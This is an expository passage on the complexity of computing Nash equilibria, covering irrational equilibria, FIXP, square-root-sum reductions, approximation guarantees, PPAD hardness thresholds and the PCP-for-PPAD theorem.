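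Two-player games can have irrational equilibria too, but they always have at least one rational equilibrium. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) explains that irrational equilibria occur exactly when a game has infinitely many equilibria. For instance, if all payoffs are zero, every profile, rational or irrational, is an equilibrium.

### A game with only an irrational equilibrium

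With three players, each expected payoff involves products of the other two players' probabilities, so knowing the supports still leaves polynomial equations to solve. In 1951, Nash gave the example of a simplified three-player poker game. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability $(21 - \sqrt{321})/10$, or about 0.308.

*Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (Orzech and Rinard, 2025) gives a simpler game in which three players each choose 0 or 1 and every payoff is 0, 1 or 2. To find its equilibria, we only need to know how much more each player earns from choosing 0 than from choosing 1.

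| Choices of the other two players, in order | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities with which players 1, 2 and 3 choose 0. Their expected advantages from choosing 0 are then

$$2y - yz - 1, \qquad 1 - x - 2z + xz, \qquad 3xy - 1.$$

No player can use a pure strategy in equilibrium. If player 1 always chose 1, for example, player 3 would always choose 1, player 2 would respond with 0, and player 1 would then want to switch to 0. The other cases lead to similar contradictions. So all three players mix, and all three expressions must equal zero. The first two give

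$$y = \frac{1}{2 - z}, \qquad x = \frac{1 - 2z}{1 - z}.$$

Substituting these into $3xy = 1$ gives $3(1 - 2z) = (1 - z)(2 - z)$, which simplifies to $z^2 + 3z - 1 = 0$. The only solution between 0 and 1 is $z = (\sqrt{13} - 3)/2$, about 0.303. Then $x$ is about 0.566 and $y$ is about 0.589, both also irrational.

Every game with three players, two strategies each and whole-number payoffs has an equilibrium that can be written using arithmetic and square roots. Orzech and Rinard construct a four-player game whose only equilibrium has probabilities that cannot be written using arithmetic and roots of any order. You can still specify such a probability with a polynomial and the approximate location of one of its roots, but the polynomials grow quickly. In Orzech and Rinard's five-player game, the polynomials have degree 26 and ten-digit coefficients.

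### Nearly in equilibrium, but not near one

We can approximate an irrational equilibrium in two ways. We can look for a profile where no player can gain much by deviating, which is the PPAD-complete problem of the previous sections, or for a profile whose probabilities are all within some δ of those in an exact equilibrium. In the example, the rounded profile (0.566, 0.589, 0.303) meets both requirements. Each probability is within 0.0005 of its exact value, and no player can gain more than 0.0003 by deviating.

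A profile close enough to an equilibrium always has small deviation gains, because expected payoffs change continuously. But a profile with small deviation gains can be far from every equilibrium. Suppose a player can choose between payoffs of 1 and $1 + 2^{-100}$. At equilibrium the player always takes the larger one. A player who always takes the smaller one loses only $2^{-100}$, but the resulting profile is as far from equilibrium as possible. A tolerance slightly below $2^{-100}$ would exclude this profile, and it takes only about a hundred bits to write down.

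Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for every two-player game and any δ > 0, there is a small enough tolerance ε, with polynomially many digits, that every ε-approximate equilibrium lies within δ of an exact one. Their proof uses a linear program whose minimum is either zero or not too small, much like the one used to find exact correlated equilibria.

With more players, a game can multiply probabilities, and repeated squaring produces extremely small numbers. Let one player toss a fair coin, and let a chain of product gadgets square the probability again and again, giving 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. After $m$ squarings the probability is

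$$t = 2^{-2^m}.$$

The game can also include a player who expects $t$ from one strategy and $2t$ from the other, and whose choice affects nobody else. At equilibrium, this player always chooses the second strategy. If it always chooses the first instead, its probabilities are wrong by 1, the largest possible error, yet it could gain only $t$ by deviating, and no other player could gain anything. With thirty squarings, $t$ has more than 300 million zeros after the decimal point. Excluding this profile requires a tolerance below $t$, which takes about a billion bits to write in binary.

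Etessami and Yannakakis construct four-player games of this kind, each with a single equilibrium. They also give three-player versions in which the error is almost 1. Solving the PPAD problem with a tolerance written in polynomially many bits may therefore produce a profile far from every equilibrium.

### Comparing sums of square roots

There might be some other fast way to get close to an equilibrium, but finding one would also solve an old problem in numerical computation. The square-root-sum problem asks which of two sums of square roots of whole numbers is larger. Such sums can be very close to each other. For example,

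$$\sqrt5 + \sqrt6 + \sqrt{18} \approx 8.9281984, \qquad \sqrt4 + \sqrt{12} + \sqrt{12} \approx 8.9282032.$$

A computer can test in polynomial time whether two sums of square roots of integers are exactly equal, by combining roots where possible (as in $\sqrt2 + \sqrt8 = 3\sqrt2$) and checking whether everything cancels. If the sums differ, it has to compute enough digits to tell which is larger, and nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough. Deciding which sum is larger is in PSPACE, but whether it is even in NP has been open since the 1970s.

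Etessami and Yannakakis reduce the square-root sum problem to finding a profile close to an equilibrium. The problem is to decide, given whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and $k$, whether $\sqrt{d_1} + \dots + \sqrt{d_n} \le k$. Their reduction uses Bubelis's three-player gadget, which forces a probability to be a root of a given polynomial.

As an example of the gadget, consider the polynomial $4\xi^2 - 2$, whose only root between 0 and 1 is $\sqrt2/2$. Let $\xi$ be the probability with which the first player chooses its strategy 0. The second and third players play a matching game that forces the second player to use its three strategies with probabilities proportional to $\xi^2$, $\xi$ and 1. Strategy 0 always gives the first player a payoff of 0, while strategy 1 gives it 4, 0 or −2, depending on the second player's choice. The first player's expected payoff from strategy 1 is therefore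 proportional to $4\xi^2 - 2$, so it is indifferent between its strategies only if $\xi = \sqrt2/2$.

Further gadgets add the square roots, scaled down to fit between 0 and 1. After the game has been compressed to three players, one player uses two of its strategies with probabilities proportional to the sum of the roots and to $k$, respectively. A fourth player earns 1 for correctly guessing which of the two strategies that player uses, so it guesses the more likely one. The computer checks beforehand whether the sum equals $k$. If not, the game has a single equilibrium, in which the fourth player guesses the first strategy with probability 1 if the sum is greater than $k$ and with probability 0 if it is smaller. Computing this probability to within 0.49 would therefore solve the square-root-sum problem.

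If finding a profile close to an equilibrium were in PPAD, or even in NP, the square-root-sum problem would be in NP. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness would be, because nobody has shown that the square-root-sum problem is hard. Etessami and Yannakakis give stronger evidence by reducing a seemingly harder problem to finding such a profile. That problem is to decide whether a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, outputs a positive number. A fast algorithm for it would let an ordinary computer match a machine that does exact arithmetic in one step per operation, however long the numbers.

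Knowing the supports doesn't help here either. Both reductions still work even for three-player games that are guaranteed to have exactly one equilibrium, in which each player plays all of their strategies with positive probability.

### FIXP

To classify exact equilibria, Etessami and Yannakakis defined a class called FIXP. It contains the search problems whose solutions are fixed points of functions given by algebraic circuits. Such a circuit takes real numbers as inputs and combines them and rational constants using

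$$+,\quad -,\quad \times,\quad \div,\quad \max,\quad \min.$$

The function must map a region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a cube or a simplex, to itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. A solution is a list of real numbers, so a reduction between FIXP problems can't use an ordinary program to decode solutions. It may only select coordinates of a solution, multiply them by rational constants and add rational constants. With this restriction, an approximation to a solution of one problem gives an approximation to a solution of the other.

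Nash's map uses only the permitted operations, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP for any number of players. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that the problem is FIXP-complete for three or more players. An algorithm that found exact equilibria of three-player games could therefore be used to find exact fixed points of all such circuits. The theorem also implies that getting close to an equilibrium is as hard as getting close to a fixed point of any such circuit.

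The hardness proof again uses gadgets that compute a function and feed its output back into its input, but here the gadgets must be exact. In one respect this proof is easier than the one for PPAD, because every operation in a FIXP circuit is continuous and so the game doesn't have to extract binary digits or average over nearby points.

The best known upper bound for getting close to a solution of a FIXP problem is PSPACE. A proposed solution to a PPAD problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a quick way to check that a profile is close to an exact equilibrium. According to *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020), FIXP is probably closer to PSPACE than to P.

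### Without multiplication, FIXP becomes PPAD

If circuits can multiply only by constants and cannot divide by variables, the functions they compute are piecewise linear, meaning that the domain splits into finitely many regions and the function is linear on each. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding exact fixed points of these functions is equivalent to PPAD.

A fixed point of a piecewise-linear function solves linear equations on one of its linear regions, so there is always a rational fixed point with polynomially many digits. An exact fixed point can be computed from a sufficiently good approximation. Conversely, the Brouwer functions that encode End of the Line can be made piecewise linear by interpolating between grid points. This explains why the two-player hardness proof did not need the product gadget.

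Dividing by a variable can make an exact solution irrational. The loop from the hardness proof, $x = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac14$, multiplies $x$ only by a constant and has a rational solution, but the solution of $x = 1/(1+x)$ between 0 and 1 is $(\sqrt5 - 1)/2$, which is irrational. Shimizu (2026) proved in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* that adding gates of the form $1/(1 + \tau x)$, for any fixed positive rational $\tau$, to piecewise-linear gates is enough to make finding an exact solution FIXP-complete.

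Such reciprocals arise in advertising auctions. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of 1 and would spend $1 + y$ on average if it took part in every auction. To stay within budget on average, it can take part with probability at most $1/(1+y)$. Earlier work had shown that finding approximate equilibria of these participation probabilities is PPAD-complete when the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Shimizu showed that finding exact equilibria is FIXP-complete.

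### The same divide in stochastic games

A stochastic game moves between a finite number of states, and the players' actions determine both their immediate payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. In a discounted game, each round's payoffs count for less than those of the round before. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) studies the problem of finding stationary equilibria in games where only one player acts in each state. In a stationary equilibrium, the probabilities with which each player chooses actions depend only on the current state. Finding approximate stationary equilibria was already known to be in PPAD for any number of players.

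For two players, Hansen and Nie proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium is also in PPAD, which together with an earlier hardness result makes it PPAD-complete. The obstacle was that, in a state where player 1 acts, player 2's expected future payoff depends on products of unknowns, namely player 1's probabilities multiplied by player 2's payoffs from the states that may follow. Hansen and Nie avoided these products by searching only for the expected payoffs. Player 1 may mix its best actions in any proportion, so player 2's expected payoff can be any number between the lowest and the highest that these actions give it. Piecewise-linear circuits can express this condition, and a linear program then recovers the probabilities.

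With three players, one player's mixed strategy affects the expected payoffs of two others, so we can't choose those payoffs separately. Hansen and Nie give a game in which three players take turns either to stop the game or to pass. A player who stops earns 1, but stopping also rewards the player before it and penalises the player after it. The payoffs depend on a whole number $a$. In the only stationary equilibrium, all three players pass with the same probability, which involves $\sqrt a$ and is about 0.919 for $a = 2$. This probability can be irrational, so the exact problem for three players can't be in PPAD, where every solution is a finite string.

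With a fourth player, the problem is at least as hard as square-root-sum. The fourth player chooses between a fixed payoff and a lottery over several of these three-player games, one for each number $a_i$ in the list. The player's expected payoff from each game is a rational number plus a rational multiple of $\sqrt{a_i}$, and the lottery's probabilities give every root the same weight in the overall expected payoff. The fourth player's choice at equilibrium shows whether the sum of the roots is larger or smaller than the given whole number.

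## How good an approximation can be found efficiently?

The hardness proof used tolerances that are exponentially small in the size of the game. A larger tolerance makes the problem easier, and how much easier depends on whether the game has a few players with many strategies or many players with few strategies. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is a 1-approximate equilibrium. The question is how far below 1 a polynomial-time algorithm can bring the error.

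### Errors that shrink as the game grows

An approximation scheme is an algorithm that works for every tolerance ε > 0. It is fully polynomial if its running time grows polynomially in both the size of the game and 1/ε. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that two-player games have no fully polynomial scheme unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. As Cheval and colleagues state the theorem, finding a 1/r-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with r strategies per player is PPAD-hard. A fully polynomial scheme with ε = 1/r would solve this problem in time polynomial in r. This tolerance is not especially small, since it is 0.01 when each player has a hundred strategies.

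Some special games do have a fully polynomial scheme. The rank of a two-player game is the rank of the sum of its two payoff matrices, so zero-sum games have rank 0. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* that Kannan and Theobald found such a scheme for games of any fixed rank, although finding an equilibrium to exponentially small error is PPAD-complete even at rank 3. Hardness at exponentially small error therefore does not imply hardness at moderate error.

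The theorem of Chen, Deng and Teng leaves open what happens when ε stays fixed while the game grows. An algorithm that takes polynomial time for each fixed ε is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme. An algorithm with running time $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ is one example, although it is not fully polynomial.

### Equilibria that use few strategies

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a nearly efficient algorithm for computing approximate equilibria. It works because every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses very few strategies, so a computer can try all the candidates.

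Start with an exact equilibrium of a game with $n$ strategies per player. (Nobody has to find it; Nash's theorem says that it exists.) Draw $k$ strategies at random from each player's equilibrium mixture, and let the player use each of the $k$ draws with probability $1/k$. The expected payoff of any pure strategy against the sampled opponent is an average of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it differs from the payoff at the exact equilibrium by more than ε/2 with probability at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. The players have $2n$ pure strategies between them, so if

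$$k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

there is a positive chance that no payoff is off by more than ε/2. In that case the sampled profile is an ε-well-supported equilibrium. Every strategy in it was a best response at the exact equilibrium. Its own payoff has fallen by at most ε/2 and any rival's has risen by at most ε/2, so it is still within ε of the best.

For ε = 0.1, this takes 1,199 draws if each player has a hundred strategies, and only 3,041 if each has a million. The algorithm checks every pair of lists of $k$ strategies, and there are at most $n^{2k}$ such pairs. Its running time is $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, as Jaillet and Farina (2026) state in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*.

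Running times such as $n^{\log n}$, where the exponent grows very slowly with $n$, are quasi-polynomial. For $n = 2^{20}$, about a million, $n^3$ is $2^{60}$ and $n^{\log_2 n}$ is $2^{400}$, while $2^n$ has more than 300,000 digits. A quasi-polynomial algorithm is useless in practice at such sizes, but a problem that has one is much easier than End of the Line appears to be.

### The best constants in polynomial time

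An algorithm due to Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou achieves an error of ½ in three steps. It starts with any strategy $x$ for the row player, then finds the column player's best response $y$ to $x$, and then the row player's best response $x'$ to $y$. The column player plays $y$, and the row player plays $x$ or $x'$ with probability ½ each. The row player plays a best response half the time and falls short by at most 1 the other half, so it can gain at most ½ by deviating. The column player's strategy is a best response to $x$ and falls short by at most 1 against $x'$, so the column player can also gain at most ½.

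We can try this on the game from the Lemke–Howson example. If the row player starts with strategy 2, the column player's best response is 5, and the row player's best response to that is 3. The row player then earns 5.5 on average and could earn 6, while the column player earns 2 and could earn 2.5. The largest payoff in the game is 6, so after rescaling each player could gain 1/12, far less than the guarantee allows.

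The guarantee fell to 0.382, then 0.364, and in 2008 Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached 0.3393. Their algorithm looks at how much each player could gain by changing strategy, and adjusts the profile to reduce the larger of the two gains until no direction of change reduces it further. The resulting profile may be far from any equilibrium, so the algorithm then mixes its strategies with others from the same calculation. Fifteen years later, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis refined the method to reach 1/3 + δ for any δ > 0. Each of these two algorithms does no better than its guarantee on some games, so further progress needed a new algorithm.

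The current record is about 0.30954 + δ, which Li and Li (2026) reached in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. They kept the downhill search and changed how the algorithm mixes strategies afterwards. OpenAI's Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee. The proof relies on the fact that such an algorithm involves only a few named strategies, like $x$, $x'$ and $y$ above. Each step implies inequalities between the payoffs of these strategies, and the largest error consistent with the inequalities bounds the error in every game. Finding that largest error is an optimisation problem whose size doesn't depend on the number of strategies in the game.

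Symmetric games allow a slightly better result. Let $A$ be the payoff table of either player, and suppose that both play the same mixed strategy $x$. Jaillet and Farina begin with an auxiliary zero-sum game in which one player picks a pair of strategies $(i, j)$, the other picks $k$, and the first player wins $A_{ik} - A_{kj}$. Linear programming finds the value $v$ of this game and an optimal mixture for each side. If the second player's optimal mixture is $x$, then

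$$\max_i\, (Ax)_i - \min_j\, (x^{\top}A)_j = v .$$

When both players of the original game play $x$, each earns at least the minimum on the left, so neither can gain more than $v$ by deviating.

This is a good result if $v$ is small. If $v$ is large, use the other side's optimal mixture instead. Let $a$ and $b$ be the mixtures that it gives for $i$ and for $j$. It wins at least $v$ on average against every $k$. Averaging over $k$ drawn from $a$, and then over $k$ drawn from $b$, gives

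$$a^{\top}Aa \;\ge\; a^{\top}Ab + v \;\ge\; b^{\top}Ab + 2v \;\ge\; 2v .$$

So if both players play $a$, each earns at least $2v$ and can gain at most $1 - 2v$ by deviating. The smaller of $v$ and $1 - 2v$ is at most 1/3. Jaillet and Farina then improve $a$ step by step by mixing in strategies from further zero-sum games. One step lowers the guarantee to 0.323, thirteen steps lower it to 0.3, and in the limit it approaches $1 - 1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.293.

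For well-supported equilibria of general two-player games, the best guarantee is weaker, about ½. Guarantees also get worse with more players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a guarantee of about ½ for three players and a general method that turns an error of α for $r$ players into $1/(2-\alpha)$ for $r + 1$. This gives about 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five, approaching the trivial value of 1 as the number of players grows.

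### Many players with two actions each

When many players have few actions each, we know much more precisely which approximation errors are hard to achieve, because the problem reduces to generalised circuits, whose gates the players simulate. In the problem ε-GCircuit, every variable is the output of exactly one gate, and the task is to assign the variables values between 0 and 1 that satisfy the following conditions for gates with inputs $x$ and $y$ and output $z$.

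| Gate | Condition on $z$ |
|---|---|
| Constant $t$ | $z = t \pm \varepsilon$ |
| Multiplication by $c \le 1$ | $z = cx \pm \varepsilon$ |
| Copy | $z = x \pm \varepsilon$ |
| Sum | $z = \min(x+y, 1) \pm \varepsilon$ |
| Difference | $z = \max(x-y, 0) \pm \varepsilon$ |
| Comparator | $z \ge 1-\varepsilon$ if $x < y - \varepsilon$; $z \le \varepsilon$ if $x > y + \varepsilon$ |
| Not, or, and | $z$ is within ε of the correct bit, where inputs within ε of 0 or 1 count as bits |

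If the inputs of a comparator or logic gate don't determine the answer, its output can take any value. Setting every variable to ½ therefore satisfies every gate when ε is at least ½.

Aviad Rubinstein first proved that ε-GCircuit is PPAD-hard for some constant ε, without saying how large it could be. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues proved this for every ε below 1/10 by reducing from Pure-Circuit, whose PURIFY gate copies clean bits and always has at least one clean output. Pure-Circuit has no errors that can build up, so the reduction only has to build each Pure-Circuit gate from GCircuit gates with tolerance ε.

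The PURIFY gate is the difficult one. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos build it from six gates, plus a constant 1 that all copies share. If we ignore errors and write $[x<y]$ for a comparator, an input $u$ gives

$$r = 1-u, \quad s = \min(2u,1), \quad a = [u<r], \quad d = \min(r+a,1),$$

and the two outputs are $v = [a<s]$ and $w = [d<u]$. If $u$ is below ½, then $a = 1$ and both outputs are 0. If $u$ is above ½, then $a = 0$ and both are 1. At $u = ½$ the first comparator faces a tie, so $a$ can take any value. But if $a$ is below 1 then $v = 1$, and if $a = 1$ then $d = 1$ and $w = 0$, so one output is a clean bit in either case.

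Errors limit how large ε can be. When $a$ is about 1, for example, $u$ can be as large as ½ + ε, and $d$ can be as small as 1 − ε. The last comparator is guaranteed to output a clean bit only if $u$ and $d$ differ by more than ε. Their difference can be as small as ½ − 2ε, so ε must be less than 1/6. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that no other step requires a stricter limit, so ε-GCircuit is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6.

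They also proved that ε-GCircuit has a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε of 1/6 or more, so no construction can extend the hardness result to these values unless all PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms. At ε = 1/6, the algorithm uses only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. Every number between 0 and 1 is within 1/6 of one of these, so every constant gate has a suitable value. The values 1/3 and 1/2 don't count as bits, so they never force the output of a logic gate. All variables start at 1/3, and the algorithm changes one only when its gate requires it.

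A variable in a loop could go up and down forever, so the algorithm attaches one of seven states to each variable to make sure that it terminates. A variable's state only moves forward, at most three times, but some states share a value, so the value can still fall and later rise. For comparators, the algorithm instead sets the output the first time the inputs force one and never changes it. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that later changes to the inputs cannot force the opposite output.

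A larger ε needs a separate proof because a larger tolerance can make a logic gate stricter. For example, a "not" gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5 is satisfied at ε = 1/6, because 0.18 counts as neither 0 nor 1. At ε = 0.2, the input counts as 0, so the output must be at least 0.8 and 0.5 is no longer allowed.

The threshold of 1/6 applies to circuits, and a reduction from circuits to games may prove hardness only for smaller errors. Deligkas and colleagues therefore reduced Pure-Circuit directly to polymatrix games with two actions per player. They proved that finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium of these games is PPAD-complete for every ε below 1/3 and takes polynomial time at ε = 1/3. The algorithm for 1/3 uses each player's advantage from playing 1 instead of 0, which lies between −1 and 1. It starts with no player's strategy settled. If a player's advantage is at least −1/3 whatever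 the unsettled players do, the algorithm settles that player on 1, and if it is at most 1/3 whatever they do, on 0. It repeats this until nobody else qualifies, and the remaining players then play 0 or 1 with equal probability. For each of them, the lowest possible advantage is between −1 and −1/3 and the highest is between 1/3 and 1. In a polymatrix game, this randomization puts the advantage exactly halfway between these two extremes, so it is between −1/3 and 1/3, and both actions are within 1/3 of the best.

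For ε-approximate equilibria, the same algorithm does better because a player who tosses a coin loses only half of the difference between its actions' payoffs. If we replace 1/3 by a threshold $t$, settled players lose at most $t$ and the others at most $(1-t)/4$. The two bounds are equal at $t = 1/5$, which was the best guarantee until Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos lowered it to 0.191. The corresponding hardness result covers only errors up to about 0.088, so the smallest error that can be achieved efficiently is still unknown.

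| Problem with two actions per player | PPAD-complete for | Polynomial time for |
|---|---|---|
| Polymatrix games, well-supported | every ε < 1/3 | ε = 1/3 |
| Polymatrix games, approximate | ε below about 0.088 | ε = 0.191 |
| Graphical games, well-supported | every ε < 1 | ε = 1 (any profile) |
| Graphical games, approximate | every ε < ½ | ε = ½ (fair coins) |

### A quasi-polynomial lower bound for two players

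These results don't carry over to two players when the error tolerance is constant. In the reduction to two players, each representative picks among many vertices about equally often. If it acts for a thousand vertices, playing one of them as badly as possible lowers its expected payoff by only about 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.01 lets it play about ten vertices that badly. Earlier proofs prevented this by shrinking the tolerance as the number of vertices grew.

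The sampling algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta also makes it unlikely that the constant-error problem is PPAD-complete. If it were, a reduction would turn any End of the Line instance into a game of polynomial size, and the algorithm would solve it in quasi-polynomial time. Rubinstein (2016) therefore aimed for a different result in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*. He proved that for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with $N$ strategies per player takes time

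$$N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that tends to zero as $N$ grows. This matches the sampling algorithm almost exactly. The theorem rests on a hypothesis that Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) introduced in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. In Rubinstein's wording, it states: "Solving EndOfALine requires time $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(n)}$." Here $n$ is the length of the description of the two circuits, and the tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by any fixed power of $\log n$.

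Rubinstein first constructs a Brouwer function on a cube with about $n$ dimensions for which it is hard to find even a point where most coordinates stay nearly fixed. He places the nodes of the End of the Line graph at the codewords of an error-correcting code, so any two nodes differ in a constant fraction of their coordinates and a step along a path moves many coordinates at once. The function's movement of the point can then be detected despite a few bad coordinates.

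Two players, Alice and Bob, then simulate this function $f$. Alice's mixed strategy represents a point $x$ and Bob's a point $y$. Alice's payoffs reward her for making $x$ close to $y$, and Bob's reward him for making $y$ close to $f(x)$. At an equilibrium both are close to a fixed point. But each payoff depends on only one pure strategy per player, and a pure strategy can describe only part of a point, since otherwise the game would be too large. Rubinstein therefore rebuilds End of the Line so that each step changes only a few bits, and he attaches a proof of validity to every node. One can compute nearly any coordinate of $f(x)$ by reading about $\sqrt n$ coordinates of $x$. A pure strategy specifies a block of about $\sqrt n$ coordinates and their values, so each player has about $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ strategies.

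This explains the running time. If $n$ = 10,000, then $N$ is about $2^{100}$, and $2^n$ is $(2^{100})^{100}$, or $N^{\log_2 N}$. An algorithm for games that ran much faster than $N^{\log_2 N}$ would solve End of the Line in much less than $2^n$ steps. So ETH for PPAD rules out a polynomial-time approximation scheme for two-player games. It doesn't determine the smallest error that polynomial-time algorithms can achieve, which could be anywhere between Rubinstein's unspecified constant and 0.30954.

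Assuming ETH for PPAD, Deng and colleagues proved that for each ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time. Under this assumption, polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee the same ε below 1 for every fixed number of players, which explains why the known guarantees approach 1 as the number of players grows. The hypothesis also contradicts an earlier conjecture that graphical games with any number of actions have a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of ½.

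The reduction starts with a game $G$ and builds a game $H$ in which each player submits a list of $t$ action profiles of $G$. In each of $t$ rounds, a filter marks down lists whose current profile does badly in $G$, until a fixed fraction $q$ of the total weight is left. A player earns 1 if the filter never marks down its list and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most $q^t$, which is close to 0 if $t$ is large. If the players' mixed strategies don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of $G$, some list gets through every round with high probability, and each player could gain nearly 1 by switching to it. So every profile of $H$ with an error clearly below 1 reveals an approximate equilibrium of $G$.

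### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

ETH for PPAD takes its name from a hypothesis about 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas in which every clause has three literals. That hypothesis says that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with $n$ variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it is false, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, the new algorithm's running time on a formula with $n$ variables is a polynomial in the formula's length multiplied by $2^{O(n\,h(n))}$, where

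$$h(n) = \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}} .$$

For large $n$ the exponent is smaller than any positive constant multiple of $n$, but the improvement is slow. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and take logarithms to base 2, the factor $h(n)$ is 1 when $n = 2^{16}$ and still ½ when $n = 2^{256}$.

The algorithm also applies to End of the Line. If the two circuits have $g$ inputs and gates in total, a formula can express that a string is an end of a path, using a variable for each input and gate, repeated for each evaluation of a circuit. The formula has $O(g)$ variables, so the algorithm solves the instance in time $2^{O(g\,h(g))}$. A strict version of ETH for PPAD that required $2^{cg}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$ would therefore be false. But the version Babichenko and colleagues proposed allows the exponent to be smaller by any fixed power of the logarithm, and the new algorithm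 saves less than one factor of $\log g$. The description length $n$ and the number of gates also differ by only about a factor of $\log g$, so using one instead of the other makes no difference. Deng and colleagues also conclude that the refutation doesn't directly contradict ETH for PPAD.

To contradict the hypothesis, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent by more than every fixed power of $\log n$, for instance by solving End of the Line in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$. Rubinstein's theorem is also unaffected, since dividing $n$ by a power of $\log n$ changes only the $o(1)$ in his bound. But the hypothesis has lost some support. Rubinstein had justified it partly by the wide use of its counterpart for 3-SAT, and that counterpart turned out to be false.

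### Circuits with broken gates

Rubinstein had to build a special Brouwer function because ordinary gadget constructions fail if a small fraction of the players behave arbitrarily. Babichenko and colleagues had conjectured a more general hardness result, that the problem (ε, δ)-GCircuit is PPAD-hard for some constants ε, δ > 0. In this problem, the goal is to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of a generalised circuit's gates to within ε. Their PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is named after the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which implies that finding values that satisfy nearly all the clauses of a 3-SAT formula is NP-hard, even if the formula is satisfiable.

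The conjecture doesn't depend on the exact choice of gates. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states it using only arithmetic gates and comparators, with each variable feeding at most two gates. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the conjecture is equivalent to the hardness of Pure-Circuit when a constant fraction of the gates may fail.

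The original conjecture also asks for a quasilinear reduction, one that turns an End of the Line instance of size $n$ into a circuit with only $n$ times a power of $\log n$ gates. The circuit's size matters when it is turned into a two-player game. Suppose the circuit has $m$ gates and each pure strategy gives the values for a block of about $\sqrt m$ of them. Two random blocks of this size share about one gate on average, so comparing Alice's and Bob's answers tests the whole circuit. Babichenko and colleagues call this "birthday repetition", after the paradox that among 23 people two probably share a birthday. The game has about $2^{\sqrt m}$ strategies per player. If $m$ is close to $n$, we get the same quasi-polynomial lower bound as Rubinstein. If the reduction produced $n^2$ gates, the game would have about $2^n$ strategies per player, and a lower bound of $2^n$ steps would only match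 the time needed to read the game.

An internal OpenAI model proved the quasilinear version, so for some constants ε and δ there is a quasilinear reduction from End of the Line to (ε, δ)-GCircuit. The manuscript is dated 25 September 2026, and OpenAI released it on 6 October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the model's results, lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

The theorem removes an assumption from several earlier results. Babichenko and colleagues had shown that, under the conjecture, it is PPAD-hard to find a profile in which all but a small fraction of the players are nearly at a best response, even in polymatrix games with two actions and three neighbours per player. In a Hylland–Zeckhauser market, people receive equal budgets of artificial money and buy chances of getting the items they want. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser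 Models* (2026) shows that, if the conjecture holds, a hardness result for these markets extends from errors that shrink with the size of the market to a constant error. For a broad class of Fisher markets, in which buyers spend fixed budgets on divisible goods, the conjecture is equivalent to hardness at a constant error, when buyers need only get nearly the best bundle they can afford.

For two players, the theorem helps to settle how the running time depends on ε. The sampling algorithm takes time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$, and Rubinstein's bound shows that the $\log N$ is necessary when ε is constant. Earlier lower bounds left open whether the $\varepsilon^2$ could be replaced by ε when the tolerance shrinks with the game. Golowich (2026) proved in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that it can't, if both the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture and ETH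 for PPAD hold. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium then takes time

$$N^{(\log N/\varepsilon^2)^{1-o(1)}}$$

as long as ε is much larger than $1/\sqrt N$. With the conjecture proved, only ETH for PPAD remains as an assumption.

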